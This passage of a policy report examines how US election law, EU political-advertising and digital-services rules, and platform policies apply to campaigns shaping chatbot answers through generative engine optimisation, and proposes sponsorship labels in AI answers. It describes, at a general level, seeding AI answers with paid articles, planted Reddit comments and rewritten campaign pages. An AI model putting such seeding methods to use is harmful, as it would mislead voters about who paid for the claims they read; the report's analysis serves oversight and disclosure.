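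Under the current regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *11 CFR 100.26*, an internet message counts as a public communication only if someone has "placed or promoted" it "for a fee" on another person's website, device, application or advertising platform. The FEC's *Commission adopts final rule on internet communications disclaimers* (2022) announced the revision that added devices, applications and advertising platforms, and a further amendment in January 2024 added the words about promotion.

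An advertisement beside an AI answer is clearly a public communication, because the campaign pays to place it on somebody else's website or application. A bought article is too, since the FEC explained in 2006 that paying to republish campaign material on another person's site makes it a public communication. Material on one's own site doesn't count, though campaign committees must put disclaimers on their websites anyway. A candidate for Congress could therefore rewrite every page of a campaign website for chatbots without having to disclose anything more.

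The rule on promotion covers only payments to a website or platform to increase a message's "circulation, prominence, or availability" there. A campaign that hires a GEO consultant to make its pages more prominent in AI answers pays the consultant, not the AI company. The definition therefore leaves out most GEO, even if the effect on readers is much the same as that of paid promotion.

It is harder to say whether the rule covers a worker paid to post on Reddit. Reddit isn't paid, so the posts aren't promotion under the rule. They might still count as messages placed for a fee, because the definition doesn't specify who must receive the fee for a placement. Federal campaigns must also report their spending, but the report may show only a payment to a consulting firm and not mention the posts.

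Consumer law doesn't fill this gap either. The FTC's letters to search companies were about positions the companies had sold. With GEO, the AI company doesn't sell the placement and may not know that anyone has paid for it.

### The European Union's broader definition

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) defines political advertising as the "preparation, placement, promotion, publication, delivery or dissemination, by any means, of a message". This is normally done for payment, in-house or as part of a contracted campaign. The message must come from a political actor, such as a party or candidate, or be "liable and designed to influence" an election, a referendum, voting behaviour or legislation.

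Unlike the FEC's rule on promotion, this definition doesn't require the money to go to the site where the message appears. The regulation's preamble lists "promotion in rankings" as a form of political advertising. If a party pays a firm to get the party's pages into AI answers, the firm could therefore be providing a political advertising service. But the preamble only helps to interpret the regulation, and it doesn't mention AI answers. The regulation also exempts purely ancillary services, such as computer services, that don't directly influence a message's content, presentation or distribution. Software that only monitors chatbots might be exempt, but a firm that writes articles and buys space for them would not be.

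Parties can still rewrite their own websites without a label, because in-house work falls only under the rules on using personal data to target people. If a party hires a firm to write the pages and then publishes them itself, the pages need no label, but the firm has duties such as keeping records.

Journalism is exempt unless a third party pays for it. If a campaign pays a site to publish an article, the site must label the article as political advertising, name the sponsor and provide a notice with details such as the amount spent and the source of the money.

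Personal opinions are also exempt, but not if someone is paid to express them. If a campaign pays an outside contractor to post on Reddit, the contractor has to label the post. Reddit doesn't, because nobody has paid it to distribute the message. A campaign employee who poses as an ordinary supporter might not have to label the post, since the campaign could call it in-house work. That would be odd, because readers would be just as misled.

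The regulation also bars firms from selling political advertising services connected with an election to most sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before the vote. A contract like Israel's with Clock Tower X would probably break this rule if it were meant to influence a European election during that period.

### Google and Meta's withdrawal

The European Commission, the EU's executive, says the regulation took full effect on 10 October 2025. The Commission adopted its guidelines on identifying political advertisements only two days earlier, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted guidance to support implementation of Regulation on transparency*.

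Google, Meta and Microsoft gave up political advertising in the EU rather than comply with an EU regulation on it, the news site Eunews reported. Sandro Gozi, a member of the European Parliament, responded that democratic rules "are not optional" in Europe. Critics from several parties worried that the regulation would leave a gap in political content. Google now treats EU political ads as violations, though it warns advertisers at least seven days before suspending their accounts, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Updates EU Political Content Policy For September 2025*.

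Google's withdrawal, like OpenAI's ban, could push European parties towards GEO. Voters could then see fewer labels than before, which is the opposite of the regulation's purpose. Nobody seems to have measured whether this has happened.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest obligations on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine and Reddit a very large online platform, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. By January 2027, both must comply with requirements to assess and reduce the risks they pose, including risks to elections. Reddit's designation matters because planted comments can distort the answers of chatbots that retrieve its threads.

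ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, according to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). The EU has designated ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), but ChatGPT can also answer from its training alone, and it isn't clear whether the designation covers those answers. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) describes the designation as covering the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information and not the part that talks. Stan adds that the platform label would have given OpenAI a shield against liability.

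Vermeulen and Lemoine say the decision could be read more broadly, because it does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions and because the DSA requires companies to assess "related systems", which might include the chat function. The difference could matter for seeding. Both readings cover an answer that repeats a false claim from a page ChatGPT has just retrieved, but perhaps only the broader one covers an answer that repeats a claim learned in training, without a search.

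In their view, the risk assessment should also examine how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources. OpenAI will have to undergo independent audits, publish a repository of its advertisements and give approved researchers access to data. The research group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right of access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries harm news sites by taking away their visitors. With similar access to ChatGPT's data, researchers could study its use of sponsored or partisan pages without relying on vendors' figures.

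These obligations concern the service as a whole. They don't specifically require OpenAI to tell a user that a campaign paid for one of the pages used for an answer, although OpenAI could choose to do so to reduce the risk to elections. The August announcement did not name any other chatbot.

### Rules on Wikipedia, Reddit and Google

Wikipedia's terms of use require people who are paid to edit to disclose their employer, their client and any other relevant affiliation. Reddit prohibits spam and other manipulation of content, and its volunteer moderators can add stricter rules for their own groups. A secret paid post may break a website's rules even where election law doesn't clearly cover it. But the website can enforce those rules only if somebody notices the post, and the usual penalty is losing the post or the account.

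Since May 2026, Google's spam policies have explicitly covered its AI answers, but these policies do not bind OpenAI or Anthropic. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites research from Cornell Tech and reports that the policies are also difficult to enforce at the source. Google can rank a spam website lower without losing much, but demoting a popular Reddit thread because of a planted comment would also demote the honest comments around it.

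Citations in Google's AI summaries of pages on which companies rank themselves first fell by 38%, according to an analysis by the SEO specialist Lily Ray, described in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026). Of the AI answers that did cite such a page, 83% left out the company that had ranked itself first. The fall is encouraging, but the spam policy may not have caused it, since Google often changes its ranking systems for other reasons. Candidates also don't usually publish ranked lists of themselves and their opponents, so a filter for such lists would miss most campaign material.

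China has required labels on AI-generated text since September 2025. With such a label, readers would know that software wrote the misleading articles described in the state broadcaster's exposé of GEO companies, but not that a client had paid for them.

### How an answer loses a disclosure

Suppose a campaign buys an article about its housing plan on a local news site, and the site prints "Paid for by the campaign" at the top. When a voter asks a chatbot about housing, the system retrieves the article and extracts three sentences about the plan. The extract may well leave out the notice, because it doesn't help answer the question. The model then rewords the sentences and adds a link with the news site's name. The campaign and the site have both followed the law, but the voter sees what looks like independent reporting and would have to open the link to learn that the campaign paid for it.

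Wikipedia's disclosures are even easier to lose because they aren't part of the article's text. A paid editor may disclose the client on a user page, on the article's discussion page or in an edit summary, so a system that retrieves only the article does not receive the disclosure.

The EU regulation's preamble states that once someone has identified an advertisement as political, its "further dissemination" should still meet the transparency requirements. An AI answer that repeats a sponsored article could be seen as further dissemination, so it might have to keep the article's label. That argument would probably fail, because the labelling rules apply only to advertising services that someone normally pays for, and the campaign hasn't paid the AI company to repeat the article.

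### Proposals for labels in AI answers

*Position* proposes that AI companies include a disclosure marker in an answer when a page supporting an important claim has a commercial sponsor. The system would detect sponsorship from clear signals, such as the code websites use to mark sponsored links, tracking codes in web addresses, or structured information about funding. The paper is about commercial promotion, but the same method could work for political sponsors. It might work better in Europe, because the EU regulation calls for its notices to be machine-readable where technically possible.

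Some chatbots can already provide this kind of information, as three did when Drop Site News asked about Paxpoint. A rule could make these disclosures consistent, at least for sponsors that identify themselves.

One objection is that labels would often be wrong. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 cited pages are secretly sponsored, and a detector finds 80% of them but also flags 5% of the ordinary pages. It would correctly label 16 pages and wrongly label 49, so about three-quarters of its labels would be false. These numbers are invented, but any detector has this problem when sponsored pages are rare. A local newspaper wrongly labelled as sponsored could lose readers.

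*Position* responds that companies should label only the clearest cases and accept that they will miss others. This would protect ordinary publishers. But the clearest signals come from sponsors who disclose their payments, so AI answers would put a warning on an honest campaign's article and not on a secretly sponsored one. *Position* recognises that hidden promotion can outperform open advertising. It proposes that AI companies demote or exclude sources that hide their sponsors, but those sources are hard to find.

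Another objection is that a label may make people distrust a sponsored page even when it is accurate. The German experiment on search advertisements found signs of this. *Position* suggests adding a note that sponsorship doesn't make a claim wrong, and testing different wordings before adopting one.

Labelling sources as partisan would be more contentious than labelling them as paid, because whether a campaign paid for an article is a matter of fact, even if it is hard to discover, while whether a newspaper, charity or research institute is partisan is often a matter of opinion. An American law requiring AI companies to apply partisan labels would probably face a First Amendment challenge, because the government would be forcing the companies to express a judgment about other publishers. Companies could add the labels voluntarily, but campaigns would accuse them of bias. The EU regulation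 avoids some of this difficulty by exempting unpaid personal opinions and not requiring online services to monitor all political content.

A candidate's own website is a much simpler case, because nobody disputes whose side it is on. When a chatbot uses a claim from the site, it could write "according to Lloyd's campaign website" in the same sentence, instead of identifying the source only in a small link. This would add only a few words and wouldn't require anyone to judge whether Lloyd was right.

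For other sources, *Position* proposes a short panel explaining why the system chose its evidence, with an option to see alternative evidence. The paper argues that ordinary citations aren't enough because they show only the pages the system selected. A voter could use the panel to find a newspaper article that the system had left out in favour of a party's page. The panel would reveal a secret payment only if the system had information about it.
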